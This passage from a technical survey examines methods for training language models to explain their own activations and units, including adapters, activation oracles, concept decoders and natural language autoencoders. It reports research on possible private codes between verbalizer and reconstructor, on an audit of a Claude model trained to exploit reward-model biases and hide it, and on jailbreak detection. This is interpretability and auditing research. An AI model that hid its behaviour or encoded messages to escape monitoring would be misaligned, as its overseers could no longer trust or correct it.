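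Because the two models learn together, they can develop a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "harbour" for activations related to tax law, the reconstructor could learn the association, and the reward would be as high as for a correct description. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev found that the descriptions from one such system were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the cycle from vector to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the system did.

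A reward that changes during training creates further difficulties. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) used a reconstructor that produced a range of possible vectors for each description, to reflect what the description leaves open. With one of the rewards tested, the average reconstruction improved, but the range kept narrowing.

Private codes can't fully explain what these systems write, though. When Anthropic's team had agents audit a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the descriptions did better than agents without them. The agents hadn't learned to read a code, so some of the descriptions must have been informative in plain English.

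SAEExplainer is less likely to develop a private code, because the subject model and the model that writes the test texts stay the same throughout. The risk with Transluce's method is intermediate. The researchers trained its simulator on the explainer's output but stopped before they trained the explainer, so the two could not keep adapting to each other.

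## Training models to describe a unit from its vector

SAEExplainer learned first by imitating Neuronpedia's existing labels for its latents, and then from activations. Three other studies use imitation alone, so they test more directly whether a model can learn a general skill from flawed labels. A model that receives only a vector can't discover what the labels miss by reading activating texts. If it describes an unfamiliar latent better than the latent's own label does, either it learned something from the labels of other latents or the underlying model could already interpret the vector.

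### A vector in place of a word

The residual stream is the vector that a model carries through its layers for each token, starting with the token's embedding. A direction in the residual stream has as many coordinates as an embedding, so it can be put in a prompt as if it were an unknown word. For example, the prompt might be "What is the meaning of X?", with the direction replacing the embedding of X, and the model completes the answer.

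Chen, Vondrick and Mao proposed this in 2024 and called it SelfIE. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generalized it the same year with Patchscopes, a framework that takes a vector from any layer and position in one prompt, applies a function $f$ to it, and inserts the result at any layer and position in another prompt. In SelfIE, $f$ at most multiplies the vector by a constant.

Without training, the model's answers vary erratically with the strength at which the vector is inserted. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) inserted a latent that is active on event-handling code. Llama described a small hill at one strength, a notification or an alarm at twice that strength, and a formal meeting at three times that strength. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024) found that most vectors work only within a narrow range of strengths, that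 this range differs from vector to vector, and that the answers sound just as confident outside it.

Training on existing labels is meant to make the answers reliable. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, paired directions $v$ from layer $\ell$ of Llama 3.1 8B with their Neuronpedia labels and fine-tuned a model to produce the label. For a label with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

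$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid v, \ell, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right]$$

Suppose the label is "city names", and the model gives "city" a probability of 0.2 and then "names" a probability of 0.5. The loss for this example is $-\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5$, or about 2.3, and training changes the weights to lower it. Lowering the loss makes the model more likely to reproduce the label, whether or not the label is correct.

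The studies insert the vector in different places. Li and colleagues put it at the embedding layer. SAEExplainer adds it after the second layer, and Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add it to the last four tokens of the prompt at the layer the latent comes from. These two methods first scale the direction to the length of the vector $h$ that is already there:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

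SAEExplainer uses $\alpha = 1$, while SAEVerbalizer uses $\alpha = 0.2$ and the average length over the four tokens. The exact value of $\alpha$ matters much less after training. Meng and colleagues trained separate versions with values from 0.1 to 1, and the versions' results differed by only a few points.

### A student slightly ahead of its labels

Li and colleagues held out 1,550 SAE latents, 50 from each of 31 layers, and scored the student's descriptions in two ways. A judge model rated how closely each description matched the latent's label, and a simulator used the description to predict the latent's activations. They also tested other models as students and two methods that require no training, nearest neighbour and SelfIE. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training latent whose direction is most similar to the new one and copies its label. For SelfIE, they tried five strengths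 per vector and counted only the best answer. All scores below are out of 100.

| Method | Match with label | Simulation, latents | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
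| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, random initial map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Llama's descriptions of its own latents scored 1.8 points higher than labels of the kind it was trained on, though it had never seen the labels for these particular latents. It also beat nearest neighbours by 11.4 points, so it can't just have memorized labels and looked up the closest one. Nearest neighbours is a fairly weak control, though, because it copies a single label, including any mistakes. Comparing Llama with a consensus of the twenty closest labels would better test whether it does more than smooth out noise in the labels.

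The student's lead over the labels depends on the simulator. Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels and activations, so it is fitted to that labeller's usual phrasing. The student has learned the same phrasing and probably sticks to its most common forms, which the simulator saw most often in training. Transluce's trained explainer lost a third of its lead over a human annotator when the team switched to a simulator without such training. The student's 1.8-point lead could disappear altogether after a similar switch. Two of the other students, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, scored below the labels.

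Some individual cases are more convincing. One latent is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label describes technical terms related to computational processes. The student correctly described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. Li and colleagues found this case while reading 100 of the student's descriptions that the judge had given the lowest rating. They blamed a poor label for about 43% of these mismatches and the judge for 11%. Another 18% involved latents that are almost never active, and only about 27% were mistakes by the student. The people sorting these cases knew which description was the student's, and a bad label doesn't make the student's description right. But the breakdown shows that agreement with labels is a poor measure for a student that might be better than the labels. The Instruct model had the highest agreement in the table but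 a lower simulation score than the labels.

The student needed a lot of data to score higher than the labels it was trained on. With 1,024 latents per layer, or about 32,000 labels in all, it reached 80% of its final simulation score. That is about 36, which is higher than nearest neighbours scored with all the data but well below the score of the labels themselves. Those 1,024 latents were 0.8% of the training data for a layer, so the full set must have contained nearly 4 million labels. The student overtook its labels somewhere between 32,000 and that total.

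The trained Llama could also describe vectors that nobody had labelled. One kind was a full activation, which is the whole residual-stream vector at one token and usually mixes many latents. A good description of a full activation has to predict which other tokens have activations pointing in a similar direction. On this test the trained Llama scored 49.7, compared with 43.3 for SelfIE. It also did better on differences between two activations, such as those from a sentence about Paris and the same sentence about Rome (32.0 compared with 21.0). These results suggest that it had learned more than which labels go with which latents.

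### Self-knowledge or shared coordinates

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, because a model trained to explain itself usually does better than another model trained to explain it. The comparison with Qwen and the 70B model's score on full activations support this. However, Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on Gemma 2 9B, the instruction-tuned version matched the labels 57.1% of the time, compared with only 43.5% for Gemma 2 9B itself.

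The successful students share a coordinate system. Measured by dot products on the same texts, the activations of Llama 3 8B are 97% similar to those of Llama 3.1 8B. The figure is 85% for the Instruct version and 0.1% for Qwen. A student with different coordinates first has to learn a translation, which the 70B model did with a linear map from the smaller model's activations to its own. When the map started out random, the simulation score on latents was 39.5. Training the map first on ordinary text to match the two models' activations raised the score to 45.2, the same as for self-explanation.

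Meng and colleagues have similar evidence from Gemma 3. They trained a 27B model to describe its own latents, then used a linear map to give it latents from the 1B and 4B models. Its descriptions of the 1B model's latents agreed with 18.2% of the labels in the main test set, slightly more than the 17.6% for a 1B model trained on those latents. It did worse on the 4B model's latents, with 32.8% compared with 37.6% for a 4B model trained on them. A large explainer seems to gain about as much from its greater ability as it loses from having the latents mapped from another model.

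Either interpretation supports using the model itself or a close relative as the explainer when labeling the model's units. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that a model can explain its own units in a way that an unrelated model, given the right translation of their vectors, couldn't.

### An adapter too small to memorize its labels

Fine-tuning a model with billions of weights leaves plenty of room to memorize labels, mistakes included. Pepper and colleagues leave the model completely unchanged and train only the function $f$ that prepares a vector for insertion. In its simplest form, this adapter is

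$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector of length $d$, the bias. That makes $d+1$ trained numbers, or 4,097 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are the same for every latent. The researchers compared this adapter with others on labelled latents from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model.

| Adapter | Trained numbers | Loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.83 |
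| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 |
| Scale, bias and a rank-64 matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 |

Adding the bias lowers the average loss per token by 2.75, about 85% of the total improvement from 4.83 to 1.62. The bias is the same vector for every latent, so it can't carry information about any one of them. Much of the drop must therefore come from learning what labels generally look like, rather than from describing individual latents more accurately. The probability of the average label token rose from about 1% to about 17%, and a model can make much of that gain just by predicting a short noun phrase instead of a dictionary entry.

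Pepper and colleagues tested what the bias contains by inserting a vector of zeros, so that only the bias remained. An adapter trained on labels from Llama Scope gave a generic label about "specific locations and their characteristics". One trained on labels from the company Goodfire wrote about the assistant providing a list of options. They also trained a new adapter on the Goodfire labels converted to capitals. At the weakest setting, where the bias dominates, every description came out in capitals, compared with only 1.4% at the strongest. The descriptions were most accurate between these settings, and overall they were almost exactly as accurate as those from an adapter trained on ordinary labels. This indicates that the content of a description comes from the latent's direction, while its form comes mostly from the bias.

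The adapter's 4,097 shared numbers can't store the meanings of tens of thousands of latents, so nearly everything specific to a latent has to come from the frozen model. That model must already be able to interpret such directions when they arrive in a suitable form, even though reading meaning from a raw vector is an unfamiliar task. Training only has to find that form, which requires much less accurate labels than teaching the meanings would, and the adapter is too small to memorize random mistakes in individual labels.

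The full matrix has enough parameters to memorize such mistakes. Its loss fell to 0.64 on the labels it was trained on but only to 1.74 on new ones, which means it had memorized many individual labels. The scale-and-bias adapter had almost no gap between the two losses. It also needed less data than Li's student. On Goodfire's latents, adding labels beyond about 20,000 to 30,000 brought diminishing returns.

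A small adapter can still pick up habits that most of its labels share. Pepper and colleagues tested this kind of transfer, though for a different purpose, on questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, Llama completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and the researchers looked for "Plato" in descriptions of the full activations. An adapter trained on SAE labels found the missing name for 332 of 500 prompts, compared with 282 for untrained SelfIE. An adapter trained on descriptions of Wikipedia topics found it for 455. The SAE-trained adapter often just named the current token, presumably because many SAE latents track single tokens and their labels had taught it to answer that way. (The criterion was lenient for all three, since one mention in about 6,400 descriptions per prompt was enough.)

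### What remains of the lead after paraphrasing

In the adapter study's main result, on Llama 3.3 70B, a student's descriptions reached a generation score of 70%, while the labels it had learned from scored 50%. The subject model wrote ten short conversations to fit each description, and the score was the share of those conversations in which the latent was active at all.

Part of this gap comes from selecting the best of several descriptions. For every latent, the adapter wrote six descriptions at different strengths, and Pepper and colleagues kept the one with the highest score, then scored it again on new conversations. The original label had only one wording, so they added a fairer baseline that applied the same selection to the label and five paraphrases written by a language model. The table shows the best result from the adapters trained on the SAE in question.

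| Subject model and SAE | Score | Adapter | Label | Label and five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | generation | 69.7% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire | generation | 59.2% | 50.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | generation | 46.1% | 36.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | generation | 38.9% | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire | detection | 0.760 | 0.673 | 0.701 |
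| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | detection | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.712 |

Paraphrases alone close about half of the gap on the 70B model. They contain no new information about the latent, so this half comes from picking a wording that works well with the test. The remaining 9 points are a real advantage for the student, though it is smaller on the 8B model and absent on Gemma. On detection, measured by F1, the student has a clear lead on the 70B model and ties on the 8B model.

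The student therefore moderately beats its labels on some models and doesn't lose to them on either score. But the two scores reward different descriptions, and the researchers selected the best description for each score separately. For one latent of the 70B model, the best description for detection was "Technical code documentation and explanatory text". It had an F1 score of 0.86, but none of the conversations written to fit it activated the latent. The best description for generation was about a CMake variable that holds the path to a library. All the conversations written to fit it activated the latent, but its F1 score was 0. Pepper and colleagues chose this example because the scores disagree so strongly, so it isn't typical. Still, a student that leads on both scores may need a different description for each.

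Someone building a searchable list of units could store both descriptions. The broad one would match queries about code documentation, and the narrow one would match queries about build tools. This would raise recall but also produce more false alarms. It might work better than having the student produce a single label.

The adapter succeeds most clearly on latents whose labels failed completely. For 30 of 4,541 held-out Goodfire latents of the 8B model (0.7%) and 87 of 3,243 Llama Scope latents (2.7%), neither the label nor any paraphrase activated the latent in ten attempts, while one of the adapter's descriptions activated it every time. Chance can't produce a gap between 0 and 10 out of 10 that often. But such latents are rare, and the study doesn't count the opposite cases, in which the label always worked and the adapter never did.

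The training label for the event-handling latent mentioned earlier was about the assistant completing a code snippet, which is so vague that 51 latents have the same label. Only 2% of the texts written to fit it activated the latent, whereas the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", scored 100%. The adapter didn't copy the vague label, although a student might be expected to copy a mistake repeated so often. Presumably the other labels about code were specific enough to outweigh it.

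The generation score is lenient, since any activation above zero counts. On the 70B model, untrained SelfIE scored 48.1%, almost as much as the labels, even though its descriptions are often nonsense. Some latents are probably active in so many conversations that almost any description would pass. Shuffling the descriptions among the latents, as Chen did, would show how often a description passes for a latent it wasn't written for. Correcting for this would lower every method's score, but the differences between methods would probably remain.

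Training an adapter on latents' labels improves its generation score, but about half of that improvement is possible without the labels. Another adapter was trained only on activations from prompts about Wikipedia topics, such as "Tell me about bananas", paired with accurate descriptions of the topic. On Llama Scope's latents it had a generation score of 39.3%, compared with 30.1% for untrained SelfIE and 46.1% for the adapter trained on those latents' labels. On Goodfire's latents the three scores were 47.0%, 36.4% and 59.2%. On detection, however, the Wikipedia adapter did worse than untrained SelfIE (0.519 compared with 0.577), probably because it had learned to name a specific topic when the latent responded to something broader.

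The source of the labels matters in a similar way. On Llama Scope's latents, the adapter trained on Goodfire's labels had a slightly higher generation score than the one trained on Llama Scope's own labels (47.6% compared with 46.1%). Its detection score was lower (0.677 compared with 0.722 for the best adapter trained on Llama Scope's labels). Students seem to learn their labels' level of detail. Researchers who want to use a student to find units by topic might prefer to train it on broad labels, even if narrower ones look better to a reader.

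### Filtering the labels first

Li's student and Pepper's adapters were trained on unchecked labels, but Meng and colleagues checked theirs first. They read the top-activating texts and Neuronpedia labels for 200 random latents from layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of the latents, they couldn't see a common pattern in the texts. For the other 45, they judged 22 labels inaccurate and 23 accurate, so only 11.5% of the 200 latents had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

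They then had a language model filter the labels in two rounds. In the first, it read a label and up to twelve excerpts with the active tokens marked. It rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens were and how specific the label was, and decided whether the label fit each excerpt. To pass, a label needed at least 3 on both ratings and had to fit three-quarters of the excerpts. The stricter second round used at most eight excerpts, and a label needed at least 4 on both ratings and had to fit at least seven-eighths of the excerpts. A third, "gold" standard for some of the test sets required ratings of 5. The researchers read 50 of the labels that had passed and found them generally consistent with the texts.

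The student learned quickly from the filtered labels. A judge assessed whether its descriptions of new latents agreed with those latents' labels. The agreement rates for the version trained on layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B are below.

| Filtered labels used for training | Agreement, ordinary standard | Agreement, gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% | 44.2% |
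| 24,000 | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% |

With 1,500 filtered labels, the student reached about 70% of the agreement it reached with 48,000. Li's student needed 32,000 unfiltered labels to reach a similar fraction of its final agreement. The filter may explain some of this difference, but the two studies also used different models, SAEs, judges and ways of inserting the vector. Meng and colleagues didn't train a student on 1,500 or 48,000 unfiltered labels, so their results don't show how much the filter added. The success of the scale-and-bias adapter suggests that the filter may add little when the labels mainly teach form. It may add more when researchers fine-tune most of the model, as Meng and colleagues did, and the student has enough trainable parameters to learn the labels' mistakes.

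Agreement also can't show whether this student is better than its labels, because any improvement on a label risks counting as a disagreement. The judge could accept some refinements, since it allowed one description to be a special case of the other. One latent's strongest activation is always on the word "forever". Its label was about lasting, enduring and eternal states, and the student wrote "forever". Another latent activates most strongly on "sometimes". Its label was "introduces contingencies", and the student wrote "sometimes". In both cases the student's version would be more useful for predicting activations, but Meng and colleagues selected these examples by hand and didn't measure how often it was better.

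The filter removes both inaccurate labels and latents without a clear pattern, which may have no accurate label. The test latents had to pass the same filter, so the 52% agreement describes the student's performance on unusually clean latents. The student still writes a description when given the direction of a latent that would fail the filter, and none of its training examples had the answer "no clear pattern".

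If three-quarters of a dictionary's latents have no visible pattern, a student that gives all of them specific labels would produce many false positives during triage. Keeping a few thousand incoherent latents in the training set, labelled as such, might teach it to abstain. Otherwise researchers would have to check its descriptions against activations, which would remove part of the benefit of working from the vector alone.

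### From latents to neurons

None of these studies trained or tested a student on neurons. The closest thing to evidence is a footnote by Li and colleagues, who tried in early experiments to explain vectors from outside the residual stream and found that the students had trouble reproducing the explanations. They suspect that a vector has to go back into the same kind of place it came from, and the embedding layer belongs to the residual stream. They give no figures and don't say whether the vectors included neurons.

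A neuron has more than one vector in the residual stream. Its input weights determine which residual-stream vectors activate it, and its output weights are the direction it adds when active. For an SAE latent, the researchers could use the decoder direction $d_k$ for both purposes, because an autoencoder is meant to detect and rebuild the same thing, but a neuron can detect one thing and write another. For neuron 8079 from the Dallas example, the output weights might lead a student to write about capitals, while the explanation it should learn is about the word "is". The input weights would suit the explanation better, but each Llama neuron has two sets of input weights and the model multiplies their results together, so no single direction captures what activates the neuron.

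Polysemantic neurons raise a further problem, because the student may combine their separate concepts into one. Meng and colleagues inserted two latents at once, each at half strength. With one latent for love and enthusiasm and another for coffee, the student wrote "love of coffee". With latents for river names and overflowing, it wrote "river overflow". Combining the concepts makes sense when both are present, but a polysemantic neuron responds when either is present. If a neuron responded to citations and also to recipes, the student might describe it as "citations in recipes", which would be wrong for nearly all the texts that activate it.

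Neurons that respond to different things at positive and negative activations would also need separate descriptions for a direction and its opposite. When Meng and colleagues reversed latents, the student's answers stayed close to the original topic ("lessons learned" became "lesson plan"). Transluce's neuron, with the east coast on one side and the Pacific Northwest on the other, might fit that pattern, but the two sides of a neuron need not be related.

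More encouragingly, students can describe full activations, which are also mixtures, without having been trained on any. They also hardly need the vector's layer number. When Li and colleagues removed it from the prompt or replaced it with a wrong one, about three-quarters of the student's words stayed the same. Pepper and colleagues found that one adapter for all 32 layers did slightly better than 32 separate ones. Neurons in every layer read from and write to the same residual stream, so a student might learn from all of them together.

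The labels for such an experiment exist, since Transluce has described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Pepper and colleagues used for most of their tests. Training even a small adapter on these labels would show whether the model can describe its neurons from their weights as readily as it describes SAE directions. If it can't, the adapter would have to learn what the neurons mean from the labels, as well as the form of a description, and mistakes in the labels would matter much more.

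## Interpreters trained without neuron explanations

A model can learn to interpret activations without seeing any descriptions of units. It can practise by answering questions about the prompt that produced the activations, predicting the text that comes next, or describing an activation well enough that another model can rebuild it. If such training works as well as training on descriptions of units, flawed explanations are much less useful as training data, although they might still help researchers choose which neurons to study.

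### Questions about a hidden prompt

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced an influential method of this kind, LatentQA, in 2024. They give the subject model an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", and record its activations during a conversation. They fine-tune a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant uses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a proprietary language model writes the instructions, questions and answers. The right answer follows from the instruction, so training the decoder doesn't require knowing what any unit represents.

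The answers can still contain the writer's own mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) includes a training example in which the user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The supposedly correct answer is that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The part about curiosity isn't in the prompt and looks like an embellishment. A decoder trained on many such answers will learn to embellish too.

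The decoder will also learn to give answers that express no uncertainty, even when the activations are ambiguous. Suppose activations of some kind come from a pirate instruction 60% of the time and a sailor instruction 40% of the time. The decoder minimizes its loss by giving the two answers these probabilities. When researchers sample from it, they get either "pirate" or "sailor" in those proportions, and neither answer indicates that the other was possible.

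Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on more varied data and called them activation oracles. An oracle receives one or more vectors from the subject model's residual stream, the number of the layer they come from, and a question. About a million training examples came from three sources:

| Examples | Task | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | questions about the assistant's instructions (the LatentQA data) | a language model |
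| 336,000 | yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive | existing labelled datasets |
| 600,000 | predict the tokens before or after the given activations | the text itself |

Training takes little compute, about 10 GPU hours for an oracle for Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a variety of training tasks helped. They compared oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, and one that got 60% of its examples from the token-prediction task did better on most tests than one trained only on the other two tasks.

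An oracle can do well on many tests by text inversion, recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from it. Anyone with the prompt could answer without the oracle. According to Karvonen and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this objection and proposed a test for it. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people, then give it a prompt that contains only a name. On this test, LatentQA decoders did not do significantly better than chance.

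Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test because the original data isn't public. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no training to about 14% with the full training data. They also tested the oracle on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. So oracles find some information that isn't in the prompt, but they are wrong most of the time and answer even when their confidence is low.

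*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticizes the LatentQA data and the token-prediction task. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task that needs no labels.

Text inversion is less of a problem when describing a unit. An explanation is supposed to describe the texts that activate the unit, so a model that can guess the text behind a vector has roughly the right skill. But a unit's direction looks quite different from the full activations the oracle was trained on, which makes that skill difficult to apply.

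### What happened when unit labels joined the mix

Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding labelled SAE latents to the training data. This appears to be the only published experiment of its kind, and it takes up less than a page of their appendix. They trained SAEs on three layers of Qwen3-8B, generated explanations for the first 20,000 latents of each, and kept those with a detection score above 80%. This left about 45,000 explanations and cost roughly $1,000.

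The researchers turned each explanation into four yes-or-no questions. For a latent about sports stadiums, they might ask whether it is related to stadiums and, separately, whether it is related to libraries. In another task, which requires no explanations, the oracle had to produce the five texts that activate a latent most strongly.

The oracle became significantly better at describing latents, but it did not surpass the explanations from GPT-5 mini. It improved modestly on some held-out classification tasks but hardly at all on the auditing tests, where it did slightly worse in some cases. Karvonen and colleagues left the SAE data out of their final mix. They give no figures or separate results for the two tasks, so the gain in describing latents could have come from the activating texts instead of the labels.

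The student that Li and colleagues trained on 45,000 labels may have needed far more to overtake the interpreters trained without neuron explanations. But the pattern makes sense, because labels of units mainly teach a model to label units, and other data is more useful for questions about a model's secrets.

The comparison between activation oracles and SAEExplainer fits this pattern. On generative accuracy, the oracles came close to the labels GPT-4o-mini writes from activating texts, but scored only about half as high as SAEExplainer. If these oracles were trained with the published recipe, which includes no unit labels, their score suggests that a rough ability to describe units can come from other training. The gap between the oracles and SAEExplainer doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because SAEExplainer also learned from real activations and was trained on other latents from the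 same layers.

### Predicting the next words from a few concepts

Transluce's predictive concept decoders learn mostly from ordinary web text. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, cut passages into three segments of 16 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes the first two segments, and an encoder compresses its activations on the second. A decoder, which starts as a copy of Llama, then learns to predict the third segment from the compressed activations.

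The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts. For an activation $a$ at one token, it computes

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

where TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder receives only $a'$, so the encoder has to learn concepts that help predict text. In a second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's marital status. They take the answers from Llama's own behaviour and keep only conversations in which its replies are consistent.

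In the first stage, the decoder learns to predict the text that comes next on the web page, which may differ from what Llama would have predicted. Training on Llama's own predictions would tie this stage more closely to Llama's behaviour, but it worked slightly worse.

On questions about two user attributes held out from training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations, and it did better on some jailbreaks. In one jailbreak, the user asks Llama to complete a story in which a teacher's slides explain how to do something dangerous. When asked what the assistant was thinking about, the decoder mentioned the dangerous act in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every other method. On another jailbreak, removing the limit of 16 concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the encoder must have been discarding relevant information.

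This training doesn't use unit labels, but researchers still need them to check the decoder's answers. Huang and colleagues used Transluce's neuron-description pipeline to label all 32,768 concepts. In one case study, Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers described Llama as worried about legal liability. As support, the researchers point out that one of the most active concepts in 48 of the 50 cases had a label that mentions legal contexts.

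That label begins with "tokens like '.'", and the example of a harmful request ends with a full stop, so the concept may have responded to the punctuation. Counting how often the concept is active on harmless requests that also end with a full stop would show whether the legal part of the label is related to refusals. Labels can therefore still mislead readers even when they are no longer used as training data.

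The concepts were no easier to interpret than SAE latents. With up to 36 million training tokens, their explanations had higher simulation scores than those of latents trained on the same data, but with more data, an SAE with 50 active latents per token scored higher. When the researchers added a known concept, such as "denim", to Llama's activations, the labels of the best-matching SAE latents were directly relevant more often than the concepts' labels were.

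### Turning activations into text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders get their training signal from the activations themselves, because the reward depends on how closely the reconstructor can rebuild a vector from the verbalizer's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

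Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The training still relied on written examples, because a verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the subject model produces nonsense, and in some early runs its text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 read text excerpts and described what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. The verbalizer then learned to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and this step alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Opus never saw the activations, so its descriptions are guesses based on the text. Their style, short paragraphs with headings, persisted through the rest of the training, and some of Opus's assumptions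 may have too.

To test whether the descriptions used a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions contain many false claims, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For instance, when given an activation from a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text doesn't mention.

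The reward may explain why such mistakes persist. A description that names the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which helps the reconstructor produce a vector closer to the original. When the researchers deleted individual claims, the reconstruction worsened most without the true ones, less without false claims on the right subject, and least without unrelated claims.

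They also compared the descriptions with SAE latents in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had been trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, from which it learned that reward models share 52 biases. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An investigating agent succeeded if it established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents that could use the autoencoder that produces the descriptions succeeded even without access to the training data. An SAE trained on general text at the same layer did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. It had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

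However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the Oxford study from the same documents. It could have drawn the study from its own weights, even if the activation contained only a hint of it. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku would help to show whether the information came from the activations or from the verbalizer's weights. The SAE lacked this advantage, so the result is better evidence about the two tools as a whole than about their training signals.

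Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether this training provides a better starting point for an activation oracle. They took the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 at several stages of training and fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA data. All of them beat an oracle with no earlier training on activations, but the version trained only on Opus's summaries sometimes beat the ones with reconstruction training. Oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding tokens were often just as good and took less compute. Reconstruction training seems to improve question answering little beyond what simpler tasks achieve.

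### Experiments on one unit at a time

An explainer may not need special training if it can test its guesses. MAIA tests its guesses about vision neurons, and *SAGE* does the same for the latents of language models. In *SAGE*, GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a latent most and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the latent, checks the real activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. If the result contradicts the explanation, it can also keep it and try another text. *SAGE* can accept several explanations for one latent, which suits latents that respond to more than one thing.

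Neuronpedia's explanation of one latent in Qwen3-4B was about English negative contractions, but "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent, so the agent narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". The agent also found that a sentence about locking a door did not activate a latent about locks in computer code. Overly broad explanations like these cause false alarms in a search, and reading more top-activating texts would not have shown that they were too broad.

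*SAGE* compares its explanations with Neuronpedia explanations also written by GPT-5, using ten latents from each of four layers in each of three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, the share of new texts that activated the latent was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia, and accuracy at predicting activations on held-out texts was 0.71 and 0.64. The accuracy gain is probably a better guide to how much the explanations improved, because the first measure is closer to what the agent does while revising.

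Testing every unit this way would be expensive. If each of the four explanations takes three rounds, and each round takes one call to write a text and one to assess the result, a unit needs 24 calls. That is about as many as the 25 candidates that Transluce generated for each sign of every neuron in Llama, but *SAGE* uses a much more expensive model than GPT-4o-mini. Such an agent is better used on the few hundred neurons that a search returns, or on a few thousand whose explanations will serve as training data.

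### What each training signal rewards

Unit labels are easy to produce, and anyone can read them and spot an obvious mistake. They already have the form needed for a searchable list of neurons, so a student model can learn from them directly. However, the student also learns the errors that recur across the labeller's labels.

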